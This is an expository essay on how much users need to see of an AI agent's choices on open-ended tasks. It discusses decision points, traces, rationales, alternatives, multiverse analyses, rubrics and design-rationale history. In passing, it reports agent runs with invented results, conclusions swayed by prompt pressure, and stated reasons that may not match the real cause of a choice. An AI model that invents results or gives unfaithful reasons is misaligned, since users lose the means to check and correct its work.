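# How much people need to see of an AI's choice of approach on open-ended problems

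## Open-ended problems and the choices an AI makes in solving them

An open-ended task has several acceptable results, and the instructions do not determine which is best. Examples include designing a house, planning a holiday and analysing a survey. An AI system carrying out such a task has to make choices that the request left open, such as which methods and tools to use and what to assume about the user. It often makes these choices without telling the user, who sees a finished result and perhaps a short summary. Research on how much people need to see of these choices, and in what form, has mostly covered software development, data analysis and scientific work.

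In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) called a problem well structured to the extent that it has, among other things, a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying that test. Designing a house has neither at the outset, though Simon thought that no sharp boundary separates such problems from well-structured ones. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) described public policy problems as "wicked". They argued that solutions to these problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and that the people entitled to judge them disagree according to their interests and values.

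Most of the work people give to AI systems is much less wicked than siting a freeway, if only because they can usually undo it. But like siting a freeway, it often has no single right answer. It also tends to resemble design as Simon described it, with clear tests for the small steps but not for the whole.

### One request, four decision points

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, writes code, installs software and runs tests. A chatbot that recommends a database leaves the decision to the user, whereas an agent installs the database and builds on it.

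Suppose the owner of a website listing local events tells a coding agent to "add search to our site". The site already stores its events in PostgreSQL, a common database. A few minutes later, the agent reports that search is working. By then it has passed at least four decision points, meaning points in the work where it had more than one acceptable option.

- The database. The agent can search inside PostgreSQL, or copy the text into a separate search engine such as Elasticsearch. The US government software team 18F, in *How we get high availability with Elasticsearch and Ruby on Rails* (2016), described matching a word across several columns of a database as difficult and expensive, and a dedicated search tool as very fast. With the separate engine, however, the owner has two copies of the data to keep in step. When the copying fails, according to Prisma's *You don't need Elasticsearch*,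 visitors can see an entry on the site that search cannot find, or find one that no longer exists. Prisma sells database tools and has some interest in the point, but Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, also writes that copying the data usually means changing how the application works.
- The index. This is a lookup table from words to the entries that contain them, and something has to keep it current. The application can update it whenever an event changes, or a scheduled job can update it in batches, say once a night. Eraser (2023), in a guide to these methods, describes updating on every change as immediate but sometimes brittle and hard to scale. Batches are sturdier, and the price is that search results lag behind the site.
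- The ranking rule. Results need an order, and the agent can sort them by relevance to the query or simply by date. Relevance takes more computing, since the software must score every matching entry, which Cockroach Labs, a database company, warns can slow searches with many matches. Sorting by date is cheap. It also puts tonight's quiz, whose description happens to mention jazz, above next month's jazz festival.
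- The library, that is, a package of code that other people wrote and maintain. The agent can build the search feature on one or write the code itself. A library ties the owner to somebody else's updates and occasional security fixes. With the agent's own code there is no outside maintainer at all, and every later repair falls to the owner.

Suppose the agent chose Elasticsearch, a nightly update, ranking by relevance and a popular library. Those choices make up its technical route, the set of methods, tools, assumptions and directions it used to carry out the task. Some choices depend on others. If the agent had kept search inside PostgreSQL, it might not have needed to decide when to update the index, because, as Prisma points out, PostgreSQL can update the index in the same step as the entry it describes. The options above give eight routes with a separate search engine and four without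 one, so there are twelve acceptable ways to carry out the five-word instruction. A real project would have many more.

The example is invented, but agents do make such choices on their own. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, observe that a developer who types "a todo app with auth" (a to-do list with user login) gets a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement without having chosen them. They had a coding agent build a customer-service chatbot from three differently worded prompts. The smallest version had 141 lines of code in two files, and the largest had 827 lines in six, including a database to hold the chatbot's state. This is weaker evidence than it may look because the longer prompts also asked for more, and Konrad and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not proof.

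Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports 810 responses from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Fable 5. No prompt named a tool. When asked to add caching (temporary storage that saves repeated work), Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 57% of the cases where it made a clear pick. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, never did so on the same prompts and projects, and tended to choose an existing product, Redis. Amplifying sells such benchmarks to toolmakers, so its commercial advice deserves some caution, but the counts show that the technical approach changed with the model even when the instruction was the same.

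A model's choices also don't necessarily suit the job. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now well out of date, to start projects for which speed was critical and Python was a poor fit. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for such work.

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives reasons to doubt that testing will reveal these decisions to users. For example, an instruction to compute a sphere's volume from its radius leaves open what to do with a negative radius, so a model writing the code has to handle that case somehow. Mitsui built 40 programming tasks, each with one such open point and two reference programs that differed only on that point, and had three models write 600 sets of tests. In 42.7% of the sets, no test could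 distinguish the two programs. Asking the same model to try again may not help much either. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis in which models repeatedly given an incomplete requirement tended to keep to one interpretation.

### What an agent can show of its work

The owner of the events site could see three different things besides the finished search box, and people often call all three "transparency".

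The trace is the ordered record of an AI's displayed reasoning and actions. Here it would contain the files that the agent read, the command that installed Elasticsearch, the script that copies events across, a line scheduling that script for two in the morning, and the test runs. The scheduling line is one among hundreds, and nothing marks it as a choice rather than a necessity. An owner who does not already know that an index can update on every change will read the line without questioning it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) criticizes traces in general for relying on users to notice decisions that they never thought to specify.

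The rationale is the stated reasons for choosing one option over others. For the nightly update, it might be that a batch job is simple and recovers well from errors. Recent models sometimes do state their reasons, so Konrad and colleagues' claim that agents leave no rationale on record is too sweeping for them. In one of the responses that Amplifying collected, Fable 5 justified its home-made cache by saying that "in-memory is the right fit for a single-process deployment". It added that Redis could replace the cache once the application ran as several processes, at which point the original reason would no longer hold.

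The reason an AI gives for a choice can be sensible without being the true one. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the choice. The agent might write that it chose Elasticsearch because it suits the size of the site, when it chose it because so many projects in its training data use it. The owner could not tell from the explanation which reason was the true one. Twist and colleagues found that the technologies models recommended when asked only weakly predicted the ones they used when writing code. This is a reason not to assume that a model's stated preferences describe its behaviour, though it is not a direct test of faithfulness, because the recommendations and the code came from separate requests.

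An alternative is an option that the AI did not take at a decision point. On the events site, the alternatives were search inside PostgreSQL, an index that updates on every change, sorting by date, and code written by the agent itself. A list of them would show the owner that the nightly update was optional, which the trace and the rationale might both leave out. But the list alone would not explain why the agent did not choose these options.

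In practice, the alternatives are the part most likely to be missing. Fable 5 named Redis as the later replacement for all 16 caches it wrote itself, but across every kind of tool, it named a specific replacement product for only 53 of its 163 pieces of custom code. Guidance for designers can also leave out alternatives. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) ask in *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta for designing agents, that an agent expose its "inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions". An agent could do all of this without mentioning anything it might have done instead.

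### Valid for the task and valid for the user

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imagine a case that shows why an option an AI didn't take should matter to someone even when the result is correct. A teacher planning a school trip asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher mentions the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The agent returns a price. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the pupils were state residents, and some were not.

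Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the price task-valid, meaning correct under the task's stated constraints, but not user-valid, meaning correct for this teacher's actual needs. The agent read the website correctly, but the teacher's check did not cover residency because the teacher did not know that it affected the price. The purchase would have passed a review of whether the agent followed its instructions, so judging the choice itself requires a different kind of review.

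The events site has the same gap. Its search returns matching events and passes its tests, so the result is valid for the task. But the search updates nightly, so a concert that an organiser cancels at noon stays in the results until the next morning. The same approach would do no harm in an archive of past events. Whether it is a good approach depends on a fact about the user that isn't in the instruction and may not be in the code.

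The teacher's mistake is an example of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when one's own knowledge or a check would have led one to reject or change it. It counts as overreliance despite all the checking, because the teacher knew, or could easily have found out, where the pupils lived. A person can overrely without being lazy, for example because nothing prompted them to use what they knew. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's answer when they also saw alternatives.

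Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the problem will remain even with better agents, because an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can still lack a fact that matters to a particular user. An agent can learn about its users over time, but they expect it will always miss some context. It can also ask questions. The teacher could have answered one about residency in a few seconds, and D'Oro and colleagues want agents to clarify the user's goal and constraints whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome. But an agent makes many assumptions and cannot easily tell in advance which will matter as the one about residency did, and asking about all of them would not save the user much work.

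People have proposed three broad ways of handling this problem. Some would have the agent show the choices it made and the options it rejected. Others would have it show only what helps people check the result. Still others would leave the important choices to the user.

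## Checking that instructions were followed and judging a choice

The teacher who bought the aquarium tickets did a careful compliance check, which is a review of whether the work followed the instructions. The teacher never made a quality judgement, which would have considered whether the choices left open by the instructions were good ones for this user's purpose.

In a compliance check on the events site, the owner or a test program compares the site with requirements that existed before the review. Search should work, and the rest of the site should work as it did before. For example, typing "jazz" should bring up the events that mention jazz, and the old pages should still load. The site either meets a requirement or fails it, and two people who disagree can reread the requirement and repeat the test without knowing much about search. Software can do most of this, and coding agents already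 run such tests on their own work.

Judging the agent's choice of a nightly index takes more than checking that it followed instructions. The owner first has to know that the agent made a choice, and that the index could instead update on every change. The owner then needs criteria for comparing the two options, such as how fresh the results are and how often the copying breaks. How much each criterion matters depends on what the site is for. Some of the evidence is factual, such as the site's records of how often organisers cancel on the day. But no test can determine how many wasted journeys to cancelled concerts are acceptable in exchange for easier maintenance. The judgement may need both a developer who knows the alternatives and an owner who knows the site's purpose. Software can list alternatives and measure their speed, but someone still has to specify the purpose.

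### Twenty-nine answers from one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team chose its own method. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

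The teams' results can all be expressed as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned players had the same odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, meaning that the odds were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce. The other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

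The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.5, and the highest has a confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66, which is compatible with almost any effect. The split over statistical significance is harder to dismiss. Someone who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 69% chance of being told that the data showed an effect and a 31% chance of being told that the data did not clearly show one.

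If the 29 analyses had come from AI agents, a reviewer could have checked whether each one used the data supplied, addressed the question, and reported the size of the effect and its uncertainty. All 29 could pass these checks, because the instructions left the method open. But the teams used different types of statistical model and 21 different combinations of control variables, the other facts about a player that an analysis holds constant when it compares skin tones.

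Two of those control variables, a player's league and club, caused an argument. When the teams compared results, one team's leader noticed that controlling for them might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. It was unclear whether the controls were defensible, because the data gave each player's club only at the time of collection, while the red cards covered his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their analyses without them, and let each team decide which version to keep. The issue came up only because the teams could see one another's results.

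Silberzahn and colleagues also checked whether the better analyses agreed with each other. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much. Analysts rated the suitability of one another's methods, and the median estimate was 1.31 among the teams with higher ratings and 1.28 among those with lower ones. Specialists in each technique later scored the analyses for seven possible statistical problems, and these scores had almost no relationship to the size of the estimated effect. The raters could judge whether a method was sound, but too many methods were sound for those judgements to single out an answer.

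Knowing what the analysis was for would have narrowed the choice of methods. "More likely to receive red cards" can mean simply that darker-skinned players get more of them, which needs no control variables to test, and three teams used none. It can also mean that referees treat players differently when everything else is equal. Testing this requires at least some adjustment for a player's position, since some positions involve more tackling. A league deciding whether to retrain its referees needs the comparison with controls. Some of the spread therefore probably came from teams reading the question differently, and a more exact question would have reduced it.

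Results vary between analysts in many studies, not only with the football data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance.

### Running the alternatives side by side

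A multiverse analysis runs many defensible analyses of the same data and reports all the results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out that raw data can yield many datasets, because researchers have to decide whom to exclude and how to code the answers. They proposed running the analysis on every reasonable dataset.

With the football data, an analyst might consider three types of model, three ways of handling repeated appearances by the same players and referees, whether to control for position, and whether to control for league and club. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 analyses. A conventional report would present one of them. A multiverse analysis runs all 36 and shows how many support the conclusion and which choices change it. If the effect were significant in nearly every analysis that left out league and club,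 but in few that controlled for them, readers would know that the choice to argue about is whether to control for them.

AI agents have made this sort of exercise easy to run. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football one. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, which left less room for different readings of the question than the human teams had. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It also judged whether the methods suited the data, which goes somewhat beyond checking compliance. About two-thirds of the runs (3,303) passed, but their results still differed. For example, they differed even on whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated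 ideology or further from it.

The conclusions also depended on how the request was worded. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and pressed others to find support for it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more of the runs in which agents were pressed to find support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. A user who receives one approved analysis cannot tell where its conclusion falls in the range that other runs would produce.

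Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents running Claude models analyse ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One question was whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. The answer a user gets may depend on which company made the model, since 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's models.

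Having the agents review each other's work did not help much. After written feedback from other AIs, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, and no other explanation seems plausible.

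Gao and Xiao had more success when they used agents to map the alternatives instead of hoping for agreement. In their system, one agent lists the choices that the researchers behind a published paper could have made, another removes the invalid options, and others run the remaining analyses and check the code. Gao and Xiao applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The agents could reproduce the main published estimates of all ten, which amounts to passing a compliance check. But the conclusions varied widely in how often they held under other analyses that the system rated as valid. One finding kept its direction and significance in 78% of them, while the conclusions of two papers held in none. Another paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used its own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. Gao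 and Xiao picked some of the papers by hand, so these figures are a poor guide to research in general. They also stress that a conclusion can depend on a defensible choice without being wrong.

The value of a multiverse analysis is limited by its list of options. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data. None measured relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions did. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this difference. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside their fixed list of analytic decisions, and at least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Listing the options is even harder outside statistics. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) applies the method to open-ended questions, where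 an AI's hidden choices concern how to frame the question and what to value. For these questions, it is less clear even what kinds of decision belong on the list.

### Settling the choices in advance

If the owner of the events site had asked for cancelled events to disappear from search within a minute, the nightly update would have failed a compliance check. Many people handle quality this way, making the choices beforehand and writing them down so that afterwards they only have to check whether the AI obeyed.

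In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a project lasting a few months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The instructions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. Participants gave the colleague a "compass", mostly a goal and the reasons for it. They gave the AI "railway tracks", such as output templates, lists of sources to use, and points at which it had to stop and report. They did so because they expected AI to follow instructions literally and miss the intent behind them.

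One participant, a software engineer, worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would pick Postgres and create a "huge dev-ops nightmare". He expected a human colleague to realise that the project needed something easier to maintain, such as Firebase, Google's hosted database service. An instruction to use Firebase would remove the risk, and almost anyone could check that the AI had followed it. But people can only write such instructions for choices they foresee. The teacher could have written twice as much about the school trip without mentioning where the pupils lived. A researcher can also confirm that an agent followed a plan and still find an error that changes the result.

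The participants would have preferred an AI that questioned a request before acting on it or, as the same engineer put it, asked "what is it you really want?" Some of their instructions already combined close supervision with freedom. One participant demanded daily reports from the AI and then told it to explore as widely as it saw fit, a permission that nobody thought a colleague needed.

Petridis and colleagues did not have an AI carry out any of these instructions, so their study does not show that the longer versions would have produced better work. Their participants were also heavy AI users from one institution, writing for models that are now old. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for step-by-step instructions to fade as models get better at inferring what people want.

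Software engineers often keep such instructions in rule files, which a coding agent reads along with each request. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, analysed 91 of these files from a large technology company and interviewed 15 experienced engineers there. Many of the rules set standards, such as following a style guide or running the tests after every change, and the engineers expected agents to automate this part of the work. But they saw strategy, which included weighing trade-offs and thinking about a solution's long-term consequences, as something junior developers would grow into with experience. When an agent produced something strategically sound, they credited the person who had written the prompt.

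Even so, some of the rule files contain instructions that require judgement, such as comparing approaches and presenting the trade-offs for approval, or challenging a request that seems misguided. A reviewer can easily check that the agent presented trade-offs, but deciding whether it presented the important ones is another quality judgement, and the rule does not help with that.

### Scoring lists for open-ended work

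A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring work that has no single right answer. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to assess work such as legal answers, often with another AI as the judge. If rubrics captured quality well enough, people could judge quality just by checking whether the work met the criteria.

In some fields, AI judges come close to matching experts. For *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI judges marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each of the criteria experts had written. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts and about 0.60 between the better AI judges and the experts. *LexRubric* (2026) reports 0.589 between an AI judge and three legal experts on open-ended legal tasks. *iRULER*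 (2026) used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. An AI scoring essays with a rubric reached 0.88 with two writing tutors, compared with 0.76 for a text-based alternative.

AI judges and people tend to agree less when the criteria are more subjective. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge matched the majority of experts on overall preference 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.44. That comparison uses different tasks and judges from the others, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) held both constant by having five AI judges and three people score the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between AIs and people was 88% of the level between people on a rubric for task quality, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics. People also agree less with each other on such work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the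 Product* (2026), both the human raters and the AI judge agreed more on the one task with an external target than on the two open-ended ones.

These results make sense if a rubric moves the judgement earlier rather than removing it. The experts who wrote the criteria for *PRBench* had to decide what a good answer should contain. After that, marking an answer against those criteria was close to a compliance check, and an AI could do it about as well as another expert. But a rubric written in advance suits the purpose its writers had in mind. A rubric for search features might well require up-to-date results, which would be no use to the owner of an archive of past events.

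Clearer wording does not necessarily bring the scores closer to expert opinion either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI rewrite the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. For medical conversations and general dialogue, rewriting did not clearly change either kind of agreement. Approval from five AI reviewers may therefore be little better evidence that a choice is good than approval from one.

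The extreme case of a compliance check is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he released on November 20, 2026, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That settled whether the proof is correct without anyone having to read 17 million lines. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields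 Medal had accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Lean does not test for understanding. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted five days later. A mathematician who wants to learn from the proof would probably prefer to start with the shorter version.

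### How the prospect of review affects decisions

People may decide differently when they know they will have to justify themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they make up their minds. Their audience should be well informed, have views they don't know, and care more about how they reached the decision than about any particular outcome. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards its opinion, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it.

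Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how things turned out. This differs from the distinction between quality and compliance, because a reviewer who asks about the process may only be checking that somebody followed the procedure. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counted separately. The advantage disappeared when the pieces interacted. Technical choices often interact, as when the choice of database on the events site determined whether the agent had to schedule updates at all.

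These experiments studied people, and an AI agent may not respond to the prospect of review as people do. The findings are more relevant to the user who approves the agent's work. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people using an automated aid were less likely to rely on it wrongly when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Similarly, the owner of the events site has a reason to ask how often the index updates if they expect to face an angry organiser over a cancelled concert, but can approve the work without asking if they only have to report that the tests passed.

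## The case for showing the choices made and the options set aside

A result can meet the requirements of a task and still be wrong for the user. The user often has the facts needed to recognize this, but can apply them only to choices they know about. This is the main argument for having an agent show its decision points, the alternatives it set aside and its reasons.

The agent's reasons are useful because they show its assumptions about the user. Suppose the agent that added search to the events site writes that it chose a nightly update because events rarely change at short notice. An owner who knows that organisers often cancel on the day can see that this assumption is wrong without knowing anything about indexes.

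The mistake would eventually show in the finished site, but perhaps only after someone had travelled to a cancelled concert and the owner had built other features on Elasticsearch. This is an argument for showing the choices rather than the full trace, where the line that schedules the update is easy to miss.

The idea is much older than AI agents. Designers developed it to record why they built things as they did, and it came up again in the 1980s, when researchers tried to get medical programs to explain their advice.

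### Recording the reasons for a design

A design rationale records the reasons behind a design, including the reasons for rejecting other options. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996) credits Horst Rittel as the first to advocate keeping such records systematically. Rittel, who with Webber described policy problems as "wicked", thought that design problems have no objective criteria for settling disagreements. If he was right, inspecting a finished design can't show that it was the best choice, and anyone who wants to assess it needs the arguments too.

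In 1970, Rittel and Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system, a way of organising these arguments. An issue is a question in dispute, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. On the events site, "Where should search run?" would be an issue, with PostgreSQL and Elasticsearch as positions. The need to keep two copies of the data in step would be an argument against Elasticsearch. This preserves a debate well, but it doesn't require people to compare the positions on the same criteria. One position might have an argument about speed and the other an argument about upkeep, without anyone having compared both positions on either criterion.

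MacLean, Young and colleagues, in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, described a notation that does line them up. A question identifies something the designers have to decide, the options are possible answers, and the criteria are the properties by which to compare them. Every option faces the same criteria. For the question "Where should the site's search run?", the analysis might look like this:

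| Criterion | Option: search inside PostgreSQL | Option: separate Elasticsearch engine |
|---|---|---|
| Matches words across several columns quickly | Counts against | Counts in favour |
| Search results always agree with the event listings | Counts in favour | Counts against |
| Few extra parts to maintain | Counts in favour | Counts against |

The first row is based on 18F's experience with the two approaches, and the second on Prisma's warning about copies that get out of sync. PostgreSQL does better on two of the three criteria, but an owner with a million listings may care more about speed than about the other two together. With a few hundred events, search will be quick enough either way, so speed, the only criterion that favours Elasticsearch, hardly matters. The table is useful mainly because it lets the owner see where to disagree.

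Choosing Elasticsearch also raises the question of when to update the index, which has its own options and criteria. If the owner sees both questions side by side, they can see that choosing something other than Elasticsearch might remove the question about updates.

MacLean and colleagues intended their notation to describe what designers could have built and why they built what they did, not to record the design process. Designers construct this analysis alongside the design. It helps them think through the effects of a change, and it gives the people who later maintain the system some idea of what the original designers had in mind. It also leaves out the order in which anyone thought of things, which takes up most of a trace.

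Readers can also learn from what a rationale leaves out. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* notes that when someone later finds a better option, the rationale shows whether the designers had considered and discarded it or had never considered it. If the record for the events site doesn't mention updating on every change, a developer learns something about how carefully the agent chose.

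Software teams have a lighter version, the architecture decision record. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes these records as short prose documents that give the rationale, alternatives and consequences of a major design decision. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) cites a 2011 blog post by Michael Nygard as its source for the practice. A half-page record for the events site might explain that search runs on Elasticsearch for speed, that PostgreSQL was the alternative, and that the site now has a second copy of its data to maintain.

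### Programs that could replay their rules

An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics in the 1970s and was designed to explain its reasoning. When MYCIN asked for a fact about a patient, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again showed why the program was pursuing that goal.

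*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces an exchange with the program MYCIN. The user is prompted to enter whether a patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) and types WHY three times. The replies move from this to whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then to whether the patient is taking steroids, and finally to which organisms are causing the meningitis. Every reply is correct, but a medical student could read all three without learning why steroids are relevant to meningitis.

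Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. MYCIN applied it correctly, but the program didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection.

MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Elsewhere the order did reflect a sensible medical plan, such as establishing that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. But the plan existed only in how an expert had ordered a rule's conditions, so the program couldn't describe it.

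*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the same problem in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One looked at the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given that answer because its programmers had used such knowledge to write it but had not included the knowledge in it. It could run without that knowledge, much as a cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

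The program could replay its steps, but many of them were housekeeping, such as adding a condition to an internal list. Swartout thought these were more likely to confuse doctors than help them. His trials were informal and he did not formally analyze the questions users asked, so the trials show that users ask for justifications but not how often.

Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, distinguished three kinds of explanation a program might give for its decisions. He imagined a program that advises on economic policy and recommends a tax cut. A trace-based explanation would be that the program recommends a tax cut when there is high inflation and a trade deficit, and both are present. A knowledge justification would explain why a tax cut should shrink a trade deficit. A strategic explanation would describe the program's overall approach. If a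 user asked why it didn't suggest higher tariffs, the program might reply that tariffs are politically difficult and that its strategy is to consider politically easier plans first.

Strategic explanation is the most relevant to an agent's technical route, because it can answer questions about what the agent didn't do. It can also be short. Suppose the agent built the events site by picking the most widely used tool wherever it had a choice. That would explain both Elasticsearch and the popular library, and an owner who wanted the fewest components could correct both choices with one instruction.

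Unlike MYCIN, today's language models contain a great deal of background knowledge and can usually produce a plausible justification on request, so the gap that Clancey and Swartout found has largely closed. But a list of an agent's steps still leaves out much of what users want to know. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) criticizes agents' traces for being detailed but carrying little meaning. A trace might show that an agent sent an email without showing whether the user had endorsed sending it or the agent had inferred from indirect evidence that the user wanted it sent.

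In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey wrote that the justification of a rule would now be called a design rationale. He no longer saw it as an objective demonstration that the rule was correct. People can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and he thought a useful rationale should cite how the previous version fell short in actual use.

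### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another, gives a more general reason for showing alternatives. Miller reports that people who ask why something happened are usually asking why it happened instead of something else. The event is called the fact, and what might have happened instead is called the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, and a true answer that ignores it may not help them.

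*Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, gives the example of someone asking why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" doesn't help a person who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot explains both. Similarly, if the owner of the events site asks why the index updates at night and the agent replies that the index has to stay current, that would be just as good a reason to update it after every change.

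A good answer has to name a difference between the two options, such as that a nightly batch is less likely to break than a separate update for every change. For the owner to judge the choice, the answer also has to connect that difference to the purpose of the site. The agent might say that it gave reliability more weight than fresh results. The owner can then disagree with that weighting while accepting everything the agent wrote about batches.

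The same answer fails if the owner wants to know why the update runs nightly rather than hourly. Reliability doesn't explain that choice, because an hourly update is also a batch. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes the general point that the causes that explain a fact relative to one alternative will generally not explain it relative to another. A single paragraph headed "rationale" is therefore unlikely to answer every user's question.

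This account also limits how much an agent has to explain. According to *Explainable AI*, which draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes of an event, because the answer only has to cover the difference between two cases. Miller adds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are used to picking out one or two. Someone who wants alternatives shown can therefore ask for a sentence on each important choice instead of an essay.

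The harder problem is knowing which alternative the user has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticises existing techniques for commonly using the closest outcome that would have changed the model's decision, and argues that the alternative should reflect the person's own reasoning. An agent choosing where to run a site's search might have hesitated between Elasticsearch and another separate engine, while the site's owner may only be wondering why the site can't use the database it already has.

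Some users have no alternative in mind to compare with the agent's choice. An owner who has never heard of updating on every change will not ask why the agent didn't do it. This seems the best reason for an agent to list alternatives before anyone asks, since the list gives the owner something to ask about.

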